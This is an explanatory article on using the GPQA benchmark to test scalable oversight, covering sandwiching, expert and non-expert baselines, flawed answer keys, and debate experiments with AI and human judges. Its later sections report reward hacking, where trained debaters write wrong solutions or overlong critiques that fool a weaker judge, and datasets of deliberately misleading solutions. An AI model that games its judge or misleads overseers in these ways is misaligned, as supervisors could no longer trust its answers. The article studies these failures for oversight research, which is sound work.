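# GPQA as a test of scalable oversight: non-experts with web access against domain experts

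## What is a sandwiching experiment, and why did it need harder questions?

GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. According to the paper's abstract, experts in a question's own field answered about 65% correctly, while skilled people from other fields reached about 34% with unrestricted access to the web. GPQA is now mostly known as a benchmark for comparing AI models, but Rein and colleagues also intended it for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

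Developers commonly train language models by having people rate or compare answers, then shifting the model towards the answers they prefer. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. A rater who cannot follow a piece of organic chemistry may reward a fluent wrong answer as readily as a right one. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. An earlier definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), was about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervisors who lack the ability to judge the answers, which is the version of the problem GPQA addresses.

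There are many proposed methods. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, a person or weaker model that decides which answer is right. Other methods break a hard task into pieces that a person can check one at a time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether these proposals work for open-ended research tasks that are hard to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such a protocol in production.

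A method of this kind is hard to test on the questions it is meant for, because nobody can check the answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. They had already tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, with human experts as debaters and laypeople as judges. In one debate, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the lying debater as honest, because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed.

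### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra generalized this idea in 2021 and named it sandwiching. In a sandwiching experiment, a model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who try to supervise it, and experts, who check the result. Cotra's leading example was medical advice from GPT-3, a large language model. GPT-3 had been trained on more medical research than any one doctor could read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed posts. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without consulting a doctor or textbook. Cotra also imagined people who cannot code supervising a coding model, and people who barely know French supervising a translation model.

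In the setup Bowman and colleagues describe, the experts have all the skills they need to oversee the model, and they act in good faith. The model has most or all of the skills the task requires, but does not reliably use them when simply asked. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. They have to get reliable work out of the model and build justified confidence that they have done so, which means a lucky success they could not have recognised as a success would count for little.

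Bowman and colleagues describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task properly, using any means the method under test allows except help from the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced that the model performs well, and the experts then compare the result with what their own careful supervision would have produced. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can judge whether any method of that type is good enough and how harmful its failures are likely to be. The goal is a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because nobody could run the final check on a system that outperforms every expert.

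Applying a successful result to such a system requires extrapolation. Cotra argued that if the same tools let people at several levels of ability match the judgement of those above them, in several fields, there is no particular reason for the tools to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best human. That seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker for a much better model, which might make kinds of errors that no expert in the experiment could have produced or caught.

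*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. The non-expert is a user who wants a piece of software but cannot fully specify or check it. The model writes the requirements document, and an expert who took no part in writing it evaluates the document.

### The first test

Nobody had tried Cotra's idea when Bowman and colleagues took it up. They chose two existing sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is mostly practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passage.

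The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant fine-tuned to be helpful in conversation. Five contractors worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions by chatting with the assistant, then another 100 without it, and gave a confidence level with every answer. They could reset the conversation at any point, which cleared the assistant's memory of it, but they could still read the transcript.

The scores below, from Bowman and colleagues, are percentages of correct answers. The group votes weight each person's answer by that person's confidence.

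| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, group vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, group vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, a person with the model beat the best model condition by about ten points, and beat an unassisted person by more. The participants' notes suggest they did this on MMLU by learning to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked it about each answer choice in a separate true-or-false question, resetting it in between, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation from the story and searched the text to check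 that it was there.

The results look weaker on confidence. With the assistant, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, somewhat above their accuracy. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but it was right on 81% of those, which falls well short of the justified confidence that sandwiching requires.

The experiment relaxed Cotra's design in two ways. First, participants could talk to the model but could not retrain it or look inside it. Bowman and colleagues argue that a success under this restriction is nearly as informative as a full one, since a team that reliably gets good answers out of a model could use those answers to train it further. Second, a score against the existing answer key replaced the final check by experts. This made the experiment far cheaper, but it also meant that nobody measured how well an expert could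 have done with the same assistant.

Another departure was that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their strategies worked. Nobody supervising a superhuman system would have that feedback. It does not seem to have inflated the scores much, as accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But it meant that participants did not have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to trust.

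### What the scores left open

Much of the gap between participants and experts came from the rules of the experiment. On QuALITY, it came from the time limit. Any English-fluent adult with a college education should be able to answer those questions after reading the story, and the "experts" who scored the 93.5% in the table were ordinary readers working without the time limit.

MMLU comes closer to a real difference in knowledge, but unassisted participants had no web search. Cotra's rule against consulting expert writing gives a reason for that, since the web is full of it. In practice, though, people who oversee AI systems will have a search engine. If twenty minutes of searching would have closed the gap, the task does not need a new oversight method, and Bowman and colleagues did not measure whether it would have. The expert score is also uncertain, because the 90% for MMLU is an estimate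 by the test's creators of what a committee of experts might score. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants.

On each task, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five contractors, who did far better without help than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on QuALITY). Both excluded contractors outscored the model, so neither could play the part of a non-expert. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating but thought it more likely that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. The exclusion was defensible, and they list it among their limitations. Still, if one recruit in five outscores the model, the questions do not separate specialists from everyone else very well. The group votes in the table also support this, since four unassisted people voting together scored 66.0% on MMLU,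 level with the best model condition.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raised a more basic doubt about what the assisted participants had been doing. They obtained the data from Bowman's team and counted how many messages people sent before answering. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and those who reset the conversation at least once were less likely to be right. If cross-examining the model was what helped, longer conversations might be expected to lead to better answers, not worse ones. A replication dataset from the same team showed a wider difference, 3.61 against 5.80. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

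A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could raise scores. If a participant knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, a score of 57.2% means that *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*) = 0.572, so *k* is about 0.43. If the participant instead hands the remaining 57% of questions to a model that gets 57.2% of them right, the joint score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or roughly 75.6%. The measured score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people can tell exactly which answers they know, and that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on the others. But it does show that a team can score well above both its members without any skill in catching the model's mistakes.

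The message counts are not conclusive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern could therefore appear even if the questioning helped, and Recchia and colleagues say only that their explanation "may" be right. The explanation also does not fit QuALITY, where conversations were almost the same length whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The same calculation gives about 72% for QuALITY, but participants reached 76.8%. One plausible reason is that they could check the assistant's quotations against the story.

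Bowman and colleagues took the team's improvement over the model as initial evidence that the model contained knowledge missing from its direct answers. If the simple strategy does account for much of the MMLU result, that evidence is weaker, because much of the extra knowledge would have come from the people. The benefit would also shrink as models improve, because there would be fewer questions that a layperson can answer and the model cannot. Recchia and colleagues then ran new experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer from their own knowledge.

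### What a better test needs

A stronger version of the experiment needs non-experts who lack the expertise itself, so that neither more time nor a search engine makes up for it. They should also know so few of the answers that they can only score well by judging what the model tells them. Irving and Askell's requirements for debate experiments are that the judge doesn't know the answer in advance, that the false answers are plausible, and that the judge can still check some facts. They give the example of a coin flip that only the debaters have seen, where no debate can be useful because the judge has no evidence to judge by. An educated person from a neighbouring field with web access fits these requirements well, because they can look up a definition or test one step of an argument without being able to settle the whole question.

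A sandwiching experiment also needs answers that researchers can trust, because when labels replace experts, the answer key is the only check left. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) cites earlier research that found flawed questions in many widely used benchmarks, a group in which it includes MMLU. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots, and its maintainers then fixed the most systematic ones. A few bad questions do limited harm when the aim is only to rank models, but in an oversight experiment they can reverse the meaning of a result. If the answer key is wrong and a judge accepts a sound argument against it, the judge is counted as fooled by the model.

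These needs conflict, as Irving and Askell noticed when they drew up their list. The harder a question is for an educated outsider, the fewer people can confirm its answer, and even specialists get hard questions in their own field wrong.

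## How was the gap between experts and non-experts measured, and what does it show?

Rein's team had a specialist in biology, physics or chemistry write each question, with four answer options. Another specialist in the same field, the first expert validator, then tried to answer it. After one round of revision, a second expert validator answered the new version. Three non-experts also attempted each question, with unrestricted access to the web.

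According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts had PhDs in the relevant fields or were working towards them. The non-experts were skilled people from other fields, some of whom came from the same pool as the experts. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the benchmark developer Greg Burnham describes experts trying each other's questions, which showed the team that the chemistry questions were very hard for physicists. The 34% score therefore comes from people with serious scientific training, and the general public would probably do worse.

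Rein put the total cost at about $120,000, not counting Rein's own salary, with experts earning almost $100 an hour on average. Rein roughly estimated that writing a question took 30 minutes, each expert validation 15 and each non-expert attempt 20, or two hours of paid work per question in total. At $100 an hour, the 546 questions of the extended set, the full collection before filtering, would cost about $109,000, which is roughly consistent with Rein's total.

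The non-experts spent over 35 minutes per question on average. Rein attributes this to their interest and to large bonuses for correct answers. At that rate, three attempts on each of 546 questions would take about 950 hours.

The non-experts' effort matters because a careless group would have made the questions look harder to research than they are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires developers who use a human baseline to report how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe the incentives and the time participants actually spent. GPQA does well on all of these, and much better than the first sandwiching experiment, which had a five-minute limit. A non-expert with a whole day might still do much better.

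### Correcting for guessing

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored at most 39% in tests by Rein and colleagues, between the non-experts' 34% and the experts' 65%. Random guessing among four options would yield 25%, so the raw scores overstate what each group knew.

The correction for guessing used earlier for MMLU assumes that a person either knows an answer or guesses blindly. It estimates the share of answers known as (score − 0.25) / 0.75, which is about 53% for the experts, 12% for the non-experts and 19% for GPT-4. The correction widens the gap between experts and non-experts from 31 percentage points to 41.

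Blind guessing is a questionable assumption. A chemist who doesn't know the answer to a physics question may still rule out an option, which raises the success rate on unknown questions above one in four. The wrong options may also lower that rate. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), GPQA's wrong options were designed to draw non-experts towards a plausible-looking mistake, and anyone who falls for them does worse than random guessing. The table gives the estimated percentage of answers known for three success rates on the questions a person doesn't know.

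| | Raw score | One in five (misled by wrong options) | One in four (blind guessing) | One in three (rules out one option) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65 | 56.3 | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4, best 2023 result | 39 | 23.8 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| Non-experts with web access | 34 | 17.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The experts' figure is fairly stable, while the non-experts' could be anywhere from almost zero to about a sixth. Even at the high end, the non-experts knew few of the answers, which is one requirement of a sandwiching experiment.

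The experiment also needs a model whose ability lies well between the two groups, and in 2023 GPT-4 barely met that requirement. It scored only five points above the non-experts, and the sampling error of a model's score on about 500 questions is around two points. Suppose GPT-4 and a non-expert could answer entirely different questions without guessing, and the non-expert could always tell when GPT-4 was right. Together they could answer about 31% of the questions, and guessing on the rest would bring their score to about 48%. So unless GPT-4 was much more capable than its direct answers showed, no oversight method could have used it to bring a non-expert up to 65%.

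Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored 50.4% on the diamond set, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4 under similar prompting. The diamond set is GPQA's most strictly filtered version. Scores varied so much between runs that Anthropic averaged ten runs and shuffled the answer options in each.

### What the experts' 65% measures

An expert validator's answer counted as correct if it matched the question writer's, so the 65% is the rate at which two specialists agreed on the extended set. They could disagree because the question was faulty, with a wrong key, ambiguous wording or no correct option. The validator could also have answered a sound question incorrectly, which is easy to do when even specialists in the same subfield know different things.

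To separate these cases, Rein's team read all the validators' responses. In 25% of the disagreements, the validator explicitly admitted a mistake or described how they had made it. Counting those cases as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to about 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35).

The 74% figure adjusts for the experts' own errors on questions they had come to accept. The arithmetic confirms this, since dropping those questions from the count altogether would give 0.65 / 0.9125, or about 71%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* misreads the figure as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions they had identified as flawed.

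The remaining 26% is an upper estimate of the share of faulty questions, since some validators will have been wrong without realising or admitting it. The experts' true accuracy would be 65% if no questions were faulty, and 88% (65 out of 74 sound questions) if all of the remaining 26% were faulty and no validator matched the key on any of them. The experts were also working quickly, if Rein's estimate of 15 minutes per validation is about right. A specialist with several hours would presumably do better, and sandwiching experiments are supposed to compare non-experts with careful expert supervision.

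A faulty question can still have an answer that experts agree on. Rein discusses a quantum physics question that critics had picked out on Twitter. It concerns a depolarizing channel, a process that with some probability replaces a quantum state with pure noise. Respondents must identify the channel's Kraus operators, the matrices *A*ᵢ for which the process turns a state *ρ* into Σ *A*ᵢ*ρA*ᵢ†. The wording refers to the Kraus operators of a "state", but states don't have them. The second expert validator pointed this out after the only round of revision. Rein acknowledges that the question also contains an incorrect coefficient.

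Even so, the first validator, who admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and liked the question. The validator noted that a solver could have found the answer by eliminating the options that didn't meet the conditions the operators must satisfy. One condition is completeness, which requires Σ *A*ᵢ†*A*ᵢ to equal the identity matrix so that probabilities add up to one. A physicist who contacted Rein after the release could also tell which option was meant.

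Rein concludes that a benchmark with mistakes is still useful, but only up to a lower score. If experts agree on 74% of the questions, a rise in a model's score from 40% to 60% still indicates that the model has become better at science, assuming that models learn to answer the sound questions first. Above 74%, gains increasingly come from predicting question writers' mistakes. Rein considers this an interesting ability, but a different one from answering hard science questions.

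This is a good defence of GPQA for ranking models, but a weaker one for oversight experiments. There, a judge who correctly concludes that the Kraus question makes no sense as written may pick the wrong option, while a model that has learned to guess what the question's writer meant is marked correct.

### How the diamond set was filtered

The diamond set is an attempt to remove such questions. It has 198 questions, compared with 448 in the main set. According to Rein, a question qualified if both expert validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three non-experts also had to get it wrong.

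Two specialists can still agree with a question's writer for the wrong reasons, so Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of diamond questions are sound. Rein guesses that the true share is near the top of that range, but says this is only an intuition. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* offers a little evidence. Its statistical method for finding suspect answer keys flagged 6 of the 165 diamond questions it analysed. On these, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on an option other than the official answer. The key could be wrong, or the stronger models could have chosen a wrong option that was designed well enough to mislead them. The paper treated the GPQA keys as correct when it scored its method, because non-experts couldn't reliably check them.

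Filtering on the experts' answers also raises the experts' score, even if it doesn't improve the questions. Suppose every question is sound and every expert has a 65% chance of answering each one correctly. Keeping only the questions that two experts both got right would give those two a score of 100%, but a new expert would still score 65%. The real filter surely removed some bad questions, so the rise in the experts' score is partly due to better questions and partly due to luck.

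LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, lists the expert validators' accuracy on the diamond set as 81.3%. The figure would be 100% if the filter had required two experts to answer every question correctly, as some descriptions say. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the diamond questions (*Learning to reason with LLMs*, 2024). They scored just under 70%, according to an article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. We would expect the new experts to score lower if some of the original experts' success had been luck. Differences in time limits or incentives could also account for some of the gap, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give either.

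The same effect lowers the non-experts' score. Suppose three people guess blindly on every question. On average, all three will be wrong on 27 questions out of 64, and exactly one will be right on another 27. If the filter keeps only those 54 questions, the guessers' average score on them is one in six, or about 17%. That is well below the 25% expected by chance, even though nothing about the questions misled them. A low non-expert score on the diamond set is therefore partly a result of how the set was made, and new non-experts would probably do somewhat better.

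The headline figures of 65% and 34% come from before this filtering, but they are often reported as scores on the diamond set. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a widely used page of model results, describes the set as 198 questions on which experts reach 65% and non-experts 34%. The non-expert figure is impossible for this set, because at most one in three non-expert answers to each question was correct, so their average cannot exceed 33.3%. OpenAI has listed GPT-4's 39% alongside an "expert baseline of 70%", which appears to be the score of experts OpenAI recruited, not a figure from Rein's team.

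Mixing up the two expert figures can change the result of an oversight experiment. A non-expert who scores 72% on the diamond set with a model's help seems to have overtaken the experts if the baseline is 65%, but is still well short of the original validators' 81%. The safest course is to measure both baselines again, with new people, on the questions the experiment uses.

### Failing to answer and failing to check

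GPQA's value for oversight depends on the inference that people who can't find an answer in half an hour with a search engine also can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right. This is almost true by definition when the system gives an answer without an explanation. The non-experts chose from four options, one of them correct, so anyone who could reliably check a proposed answer could have checked all four and picked the correct one. The non-experts scored 34%, which means they mostly couldn't do this.

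An argument for an answer may help an outsider check it by dividing the problem into steps. A chemist might not know where to begin on the Kraus question, but if a model says that the operators must satisfy the completeness condition, the chemist can look up the condition, multiply the matrices and rule out any option that fails. A misleading argument could make the chemist worse at the task by citing a real condition that doesn't settle the question. GPQA's human scores can't show which effect is larger, because the non-experts worked without such arguments.

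Some evidence suggests that checking can be far easier than answering. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) tested models on both tasks, using a much stronger model as the reference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques of answers agreed with the reference model's 95.3% of the time. This is less impressive if most of the critiques deserved the same verdict, because a model could then score well by always giving it. Judging a critique is also a much narrower task than judging a whole solution, because the model only has to check for a specific error.

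The best recent comparison with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Non-experts chose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after reading an exchange with an AI system. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, in which a single copy argued for one of the claims and the judge could ask questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

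The same people can judge better than they can answer, but this depends on how the arguments are presented. The debate result is also modest in absolute terms. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, and the judges started below that because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. These claims are also probably easier to argue about in plain language than a problem in organic chemistry.

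In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges on a set of tasks that included GPQA. On the tasks where debaters had no text hidden from the judge, the weaker models did little or no better after reading a debate than when they answered alone. One explanation they suggest is that developers fine-tune models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate is unfamiliar to them. If so, a model's failure as a judge is weaker evidence of how a person would do.

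Kenton and colleagues also reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, which raises the human baselines. By the blind-guessing formula, a non-expert who knows 12% of the answers would score 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88, or 56%, and an expert who knows 53% would score about 77%. A judge who scores 60% in a two-option debate on GPQA is therefore about four points above an unaided non-expert, even though 60% looks close to the experts' published 65%.

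## What have oversight and debate experiments found on GPQA and similar questions?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates and consultancies on nine sets of questions, two of which they made from GPQA. They took 128 two-option questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. To save time and money, they used models as judges in place of human supervisors. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

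In each debate, two copies of Gemini argued for three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The researchers ran each consultancy twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

In the plain version of GPQA, the debaters and the judge saw only the question and the two options. In the version with an information asymmetry, the debaters could also read an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which the judge could not see. The debaters could quote from the explanation, and an automatic check showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. An honest debater only has to quote the expert, while the opponent has to find support for a wrong answer in an explanation of the right one. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a superhuman system would have such a quotation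 checker.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. A judge answering alone is a tougher comparison. On the three tasks with a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than alone. But all of them did better still when they could read the text, so the debates conveyed only part of what it contained.

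On five text-only tasks with no hidden text, including plain GPQA, GPT-3.5 did better after a debate than alone (*p* = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro's difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.1), and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so that result is not very informative about supervising a stronger model. Together, these results are weak evidence for debate, because even if debate made no difference, four such comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

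These comparisons also pool GPQA with four easier sets (exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles and common misconceptions), so a gain on the easier sets could hide a loss on GPQA.

Debate may do worse on GPQA because an honest debater has to know why the correct answer is correct, and even Claude 3 Opus answered only about half of the diamond questions correctly in 2024. A debate between two models that can't solve a problem may give the judge little more than two confident guesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro may not have had much of that advantage on plain GPQA.

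A good argument does not always lead the judge to the right answer. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's case.

### Models that choose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it has chosen. This is closer to real use, where nobody tells an AI system to defend the wrong answer half the time. On the tasks without a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% just by agreeing with it. The judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would risk reinforcing the consultant's mistakes.

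When a second copy argued against the chosen answer, the judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. With 84 right answers for every 16 wrong ones, a judge has to catch over five percentage points more of the wrong answers to make up for each point lost on the right ones. The judges didn't catch that many more, so compared with open consultancy, the strongest judge's overall accuracy stayed about the same and the weaker judges' fell. Debate may still be the better source of training feedback if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

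*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA questions on which two models gave different answers and exactly one was right. Neither model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen. There were 126 such questions for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 101 for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

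The researchers compared three ways of informing the judge. In the first, the judge read arguments that the two models had written separately. In the second, it read a five-turn debate in which each model defended its original answer. In the third, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point on which they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GPQA.

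| Models | Judge | Judge alone | Better model alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 26.2 | 60.3 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 22.8 | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma 3 4B | 22.8 | 65.4 | 45.2 | 46.8 | 74.3 |

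The judges were roughly two to three times as accurate after a debate as they were alone, but most of that gain came from having fewer answers to choose from. Alone, they scored about as well as guessing among four options. The debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so guessing would then score 50%. Gemma's scores after debate, 50.0% and 46.8%, are no better than that. GPT-4o-mini did beat 50%, but it scored only about four points higher than the better of the two models it was judging, which is within the sampling error for so few questions.

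Disagreement resolution scored higher than debate in all four rows, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The judge had very little effect on this result, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases across all three question sets in the study, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 77.2% therefore mainly measures how often GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on the right answer after discussion.

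That could be a good way to combine the knowledge of two cooperative models, but it isn't evidence that a weak supervisor can catch a strong model's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn that two models may agree on a wrong answer. They also exclude every question that both models initially got wrong, where a supervisor would most need help.

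### Training models to debate

These experiments prompted existing models to argue. The original proposal for debate was to train the debaters, using the judge's verdict as their reward, in the hope that honesty would become the winning strategy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them, and a weaker model judged the result. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

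Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability probably matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has started to fall.

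In early runs, the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Such a limit could be a serious handicap on GPQA, where a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error in a quantum mechanics calculation to a non-expert. Still, the results suggest that experiments with untrained debaters may understate what debate can do.

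### Flawed solutions for GPQA

Testing human judges on GPQA requires misleading arguments as well as questions, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides them in a dataset called GPQA Diamond Plus. It covers 191 of the 198 diamond questions, each with a correct step-by-step solution and a flawed one that leads to a wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts, and 20 specialists checked and edited them. Seventeen had PhDs in relevant fields, and the other three had master's degrees or had completed part of a PhD.

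The researchers asked for errors subtle enough to deceive someone with limited scientific training, even one with time to search the web and use a calculator. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 draft solutions and accepted the other 33 as they were. In 19 cases the researchers changed the answer options, usually because the specialists couldn't otherwise construct a convincing wrong argument.

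They marked the remaining seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of these, one of the original GPQA validators had also expressed doubt. The seven make up 3.5% of the 198 diamond questions, which fits Rein's guess that nearly all of the diamond questions are sound. The specialists' check isn't fully independent, because they read a worked solution before giving their opinion, and it is easier to accept an argument than to reach the same answer alone.

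The set also records the step where each flawed solution first goes wrong, so researchers can test whether a judge can locate an error as well as detect one. A judge could detect every flaw without understanding any of them by rejecting every solution. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but much worse at identifying the error, a difference that a debate experiment would not show if it counted only right and wrong verdicts.

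The location of an error can be debatable even when the correct solution is available for comparison. Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the specialists' 73.8% of the time. They used this figure in place of a human expert baseline, which they didn't have for GPQA. A judge who locates 70% of the errors may therefore be less than 30 percentage points below the practical maximum.

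The researchers didn't collect a baseline for non-experts either, so they haven't tested whether the flawed solutions fool non-experts as intended. Specialists may misjudge what convinces non-experts, and the errors they plant may differ from those a model trained to win debates would make.

### Human judges on other questions

No published experiment appears to have asked human non-experts to judge AI answers or arguments on GPQA questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes close in subject matter: participants who knew basic physics, chemistry and mathematics judged a model's answers to problems at the level of competitive exams. Most evidence on human judges comes from other fields.

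In the first *Confirmation bias* experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting them.

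Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Their overall accuracy was not statistically significantly higher, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong. Kenton's team found a similar pattern with AI judges in 2024, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

Participants had no access to outside sources and spent about seven minutes on each question. The second experiment was closer to GPQA's conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to work through 48 two-option questions from the same fields over several weeks. Participants read GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants also received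 a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

Participants with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Poor guidance may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Again, neither group scored higher than it would have by always accepting the AI's answer.

Ten other people answered the same questions with web search but no AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the participants who saw GPT-4's answer but no guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The AI's answers probably pulled both weak and strong participants' scores towards 75%. However, ten people are too few to measure the average without AI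 precisely, and the researchers didn't assign them to this group at random.

These questions are also much easier than GPQA's. Corrected for guessing between two options, the unaided score of 73% means that people found the answer to about 46% of the questions. The same correction gives about 12% for GPQA's non-experts, who spent longer on each question. On GPQA, a judge would be much less likely to find the answer by search and would depend more on the AI's argument.

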